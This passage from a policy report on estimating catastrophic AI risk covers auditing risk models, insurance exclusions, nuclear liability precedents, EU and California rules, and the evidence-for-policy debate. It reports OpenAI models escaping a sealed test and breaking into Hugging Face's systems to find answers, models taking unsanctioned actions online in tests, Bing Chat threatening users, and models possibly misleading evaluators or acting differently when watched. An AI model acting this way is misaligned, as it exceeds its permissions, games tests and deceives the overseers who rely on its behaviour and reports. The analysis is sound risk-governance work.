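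The experts were also unsure how anyone could check an estimate without waiting for a catastrophe. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. For AI, the experts suggested checking parts of a risk model. Researchers could run a randomised trial in which some novices attempt a hacking task with an AI system and others without it, then compare the difference in results with the difference assumed in the risk model. They could also vary each input to see which affect the estimate most.

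These checks are useful, but a model can pass both and still leave out the most dangerous scenario. Even a long comparison with real losses might not reveal the omission. Large American banks' VaR models passed this kind of check until the crisis began. Similarly, if a ransomware model correctly predicted the damage in five ordinary years, that would provide little evidence about a rare attack that spreads everywhere.

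Some participants recommended using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models disagree, the reasons for the disagreement show which assumptions matter. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models based on the same incident reports and the judgments of the same few experts may share the same errors. According to Jackson and colleagues, models could still be useful even if they agree only on which precaution would reduce the risk most.

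Keeping a model up to date is also difficult. The participants thought that analysts should revise it when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates. But the baseline may disappear, because as more criminals use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison. The old baseline will become outdated, but a new one based on recent data will already include some of AI's effect.

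Some participants worried about using language models in place of human experts, but there was also strong interest in whether this could work. An AI system asked to estimate the danger of AI might give misleading answers if it can tell what they are for.

### Checks on a developer's estimate

Some participants thought AI developers should produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. The workshop also warned against letting an organisation audit a model it had helped a developer build. An outside auditor could find many of the weaknesses described here without making its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The table applies four questions to the ransomware model and to the earlier failures.

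| Question | Ransomware model | Earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Where does each input come from, and what period does it cover? | Mostly the past two or three years of reports by police, government agencies, the press and security firms | About 400 years of earthquakes at TEPCO, five years of prices at UBS |
| Which inputs never change? | The 700 affiliates | The maximum magnitude in each region of the Japan Trench |
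| What is the largest loss the model can produce? | The loss when every factor is at its highest value | The flood from a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima |
| What did the analysts leave out? | New kinds of attack, improved defences and a separate estimate of the tail | Several fault segments breaking together, and losses on super senior CDOs |

An input's source matters as well as its date. Security firms sell protection against ransomware and may benefit from high figures, while victims often keep attacks quiet, which makes the figures too low. Sources can also use the same word for different things. One report cited by Murray and colleagues counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They calculate that this would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved, compared with 200 a year for each group in their model. Either number could be right for some definition of an attempt,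 but combining one source's attempts with another's success rate would be meaningless.

To find the largest event, the auditor can set every factor to its highest value. If these are 40 attackers, 500 attempts each, a 10% chance of success and $5 million in damage, the largest possible average loss is $10 billion a year, and the model treats anything above that as impossible. The developer should then have to justify this limit with a reason from outside the record, such as a cap on how many computers share the same software. If the only reason is that no past attack has cost more, the model has the same flaw as the design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi.

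The auditor should also ask the developer to work backwards from a catastrophe, as in a reverse stress test. If no combination of inputs to the risk model produces a catastrophe, the low estimate comes from how the analysts built the model and is not a finding about AI. A very small probability is often the product of the probabilities of many steps that the analysts assumed were independent, so the auditor can repeat the calculation with steps that succeed or fail together.

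For each scenario that the developer left out, the auditor can calculate how likely it would have to be to matter. Suppose the included scenarios have an expected loss of $1 billion a year and the excluded one would cost $100 billion. If the excluded scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year, leaving it out halves the estimate. Even at 0.1%, it would add a tenth to the total. To justify leaving the scenario out, the developer needs evidence that its chance is well below 0.1%, and a few years without such an event can't provide that.

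The workshop participants recommended that analysts keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. An auditor should also ask which assumptions and results the developer rejected, who rejected them and why. An auditor who asked this at TEPCO in 2009 would have found the 15.7-metre calculation, and one who asked it at UBS before the crisis would have found the harsher assumptions that the bank had discarded.

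## Acting without a loss record: insurers, regulators and sceptics

An auditor can show that a developer's risk estimate is badly supported, but insurers and governments often have to act before anyone has a better one. Insurers have mostly responded to AI by refusing to cover it or capping their potential losses.

### What insurers exclude and what they still cover

Most of the standard policies that insure American companies against lawsuits and accidents were written before generative AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. This is about to change, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI, and by April 2026 regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R.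 Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, under which a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. AIG has permission for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it.

Insurers have some AI losses to study. The total number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. But the known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so their average depends almost entirely on the largest few.

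Insurers also worry that thousands of companies rely on the same few AI models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim every year. It should expect to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $130 million. If a single fault in a shared model would trigger all the claims together, the expected cost is the same, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. It would then have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss.

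Some insurers still cover AI. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with a customer and pays if the customer's AI does worse. Two specialist firms, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), cover up to $25 million and $50 million per customer respectively. A cap lets an insurer sell cover without knowing how likely an extreme loss is, although the same fault in many customers' systems could still make it pay the maximum to all of them at once. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic paid in its settlement.

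CSIS reproduces an industry table of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This count exaggerates the gap, because a risk that one type of policy covers still counts as excluded under the other seven. But insurers are also exposed to AI risks they haven't charged for. AIUC and its co-authors estimated in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention the risk. UBS had similarly overlooked the risk in its super senior CDOs.

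The exclusions are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones may refuse them all, even if the average risk is low, and CSIS considers this the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove exaggerated. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

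### Loss data, licensed verifiers and a federal backstop

CSIS wants the US government to start by building a database of AI incidents, modelled on a system in which pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Reporting would be voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database would help insurers price ordinary claims, but even thousands of reports of wrong invoices would do little to help them estimate the risk of a failure that hits every company at once.

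CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against a standard, so that insurers can see how customers use AI. A Connecticut law passed in June 2026 allows the state to license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in some states bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that failed too many systems could still lose its customers. Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS research.

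For the largest losses, CSIS recommends a federal *backstop*, a promise that the government will pay for losses above a certain level. AIUC and its co-authors sketch a version in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool the next tens of billions. Under the CSIS proposal, Congress would prepare the backstop now but wait for loss data before setting its terms. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if it were never needed. This seems too optimistic, because companies may take more risk once they know the government will pay.

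### Nuclear power before it had a loss history

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover an accident at a commercial reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the owners of large reactors to buy all the private cover available, which was then $60 million. The government provided up to $500 million more, and the Act capped the owner's liability at the combined $560 million.

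Nobody had to know the probability of an accident to set these amounts. The first was what insurers were willing to lose, and Congress simply chose the second. A government study from the same year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, more than 12 times the cap.

In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's share with an industry pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's private insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. CSIS prefers this design to the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which AIUC and its co-authors criticise as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness.

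Critics of Price-Anderson call it a subsidy too, because the cap spares owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion. Full insurance would cost at least $1 million a year. With liability capped at $15 billion, the owner needs cover costing at least $150,000 a year, and the public bears the remaining expected loss of $850,000 a year. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the public bears $8.5 million a year. Congress passed the act without an estimate of this probability, but the size of the subsidy depends on it.

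CSIS points out that the Act would need large changes to work for AI. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, and a reactor accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, which might argue for years about whether they had suffered a single event. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers were in dispute until 2024 over about $1.4 billion of claims, because the insurers said the attack was an act of war.

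### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can also show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on catastrophic and other large-scale risks, applies only to the most advanced models.

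Developers who sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each such risk, but they may do so in words. One of the Code's examples pairs a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". Developers may use data on past incidents, but also other sources such as forecasts and interviews with experts. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the requirement as a major advance, because companies often leave out the steps by which a model could cause harm. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define them and that experts have not agreed on any.

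A developer must also define levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. Neither the Code nor General Design Criterion 2, the American rule for nuclear plants, specifies the size of this margin. But the Code requires the margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer whose earlier "low" ratings had proved wrong should therefore add a larger margin. Under the Code, developers should also look for risks by extrapolating from current trends in research and adoption, rather than relying on a clean record alone.

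California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. The law requires neither a probability estimate nor historical data, and it doesn't say how likely a disaster must be to count as foreseeable, a question on which Japanese courts disagreed after Fukushima.

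SB 53 could help create a record. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 the state must produce an annual summary. But most events that count as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models got out of a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Because the break-in injured nobody, SB 53 probably wouldn't require a developer to report a similar one unless the model had also deceived the developer. A summary that omits such near misses could show no incidents for years while the danger grew.

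### How a developer can support a rating of "low"

Suppose a developer rates the risk that its new model will attack outside computers without permission as "low". With no past disasters to count, it can count what the model does in tests instead. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%.

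If the new model took no unsanctioned actions in 122 similar runs, the upper limit on the rate would be about 2.5%, by the rule of three. This would be good evidence of improvement. But if customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, a rate of 2.5% would mean 25,000 unsanctioned actions daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

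The developer therefore has to support most of the rating with other arguments. It might show that the model is too weak to get into well-defended systems, or that monitoring stops most attempts before they do damage. It also has to argue that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Outsiders can examine these claims only if the developer publishes them and defines "low", which could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100 to one developer and 1 in 100,000 to another.

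### Should policy wait for better evidence?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They call these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they find no past cases, theory or track record that could support them.

They also think the way forecasters are scored may raise their estimates. Under one common rule, forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they give a probability of zero to something that then happens, but almost no penalty for overestimating a tiny probability. An unsure forecaster therefore does better to choose a high figure.

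Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is political. They argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people affected, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero seems to justify any restriction.

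Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence of harm has its own bias. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Evidence can also look good until just before a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and nine successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 28% per flight.

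Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but we can't tell from it whether AI is more like tobacco or the many products that turned out to be safe.

They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing rules about what companies may do with AI. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 of these, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides disagree mainly about restricting the development or release of AI before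 it has caused serious harm.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who might reasonably reject it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to express this uncertainty without a single probability. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star. But the three hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure the *belief* in a star and the higher one the *plausibility*, and the gap between them is a measure of ignorance.

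Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe might mean that a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe and the rest points against it. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. A government might restrict AI in the first case and pay for research in the second. The distinction is useful, although someone still has to judge how strong the evidence is.

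The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that precaution can do harm that never appears on record. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later removed the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the limits had stayed, nobody could have counted the benefits lost.

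Rules that produce evidence might also lead to unjustified restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded officials to act. That is a good answer if officials remember that requiring reports will itself raise the number of incidents recorded.

### Three rules that need no precise probability

A government can avoid part of this dispute by choosing a rule that doesn't depend on the exact risk. It can require a safety margin, so that developers treat a model as more dangerous than their tests suggest.

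A regulator can also forbid some outcomes, however unlikely they are. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees, so for now a regulator that wants a strict limit may have to ban a whole type of model or use.

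Or it can choose measures that are worth taking across a wide range of estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Better screening of synthetic biology orders and security testing for hospitals and power grids would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

The table gives an invented example of each rule, for a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The last column is the yearly probability of the catastrophe above which the measure is better than doing nothing. It equals the measure's net yearly cost divided by the damage it would prevent if the catastrophe were certain to happen without it.

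| Rule | Example | Yearly cost if there is no risk | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful across many estimates | Better defences for hospitals and power grids | $0.5 billion, after other benefits | 20% | 0.25% |
| Safety margin | Longer testing before release | $20 billion | 50% | 4% |
| Limit on outcomes | Ban on the most capable models | $200 billion | 100% | 20% |

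Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% could agree on the defences but would disagree about longer testing, and neither should support the ban. The thresholds also depend on the damage. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, each threshold falls to a tenth of its value. If the cost is infinite, every measure is worthwhile however small the catastrophe's probability, which is the problem of Pascal's wager again. A government using this method therefore has to put a finite value on the worst case.

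Some of the drawbacks are hard to express in money. If the risk proves small, a safety margin will have delayed useful products, including ones that might have saved lives. A ban could have greater drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments would need continuing control over which models anyone may publish to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They expect rivals to match the leading models within months anyway. If they are right, a ban in one country would remove much less of the risk than the 100% shown in the table.

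Even measures that look harmless need checking against the high estimates of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more competition and open models, which spread power and help defenders, but they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their approach also assumes that society has time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed. In that case hospitals, for example, might not adapt in time, because they can't replace all their computers in a few months.

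The cheapest option also protects the least. If the yearly risk were 10%, the defences in the table would save far more than they cost but would only reduce the risk to 8%.
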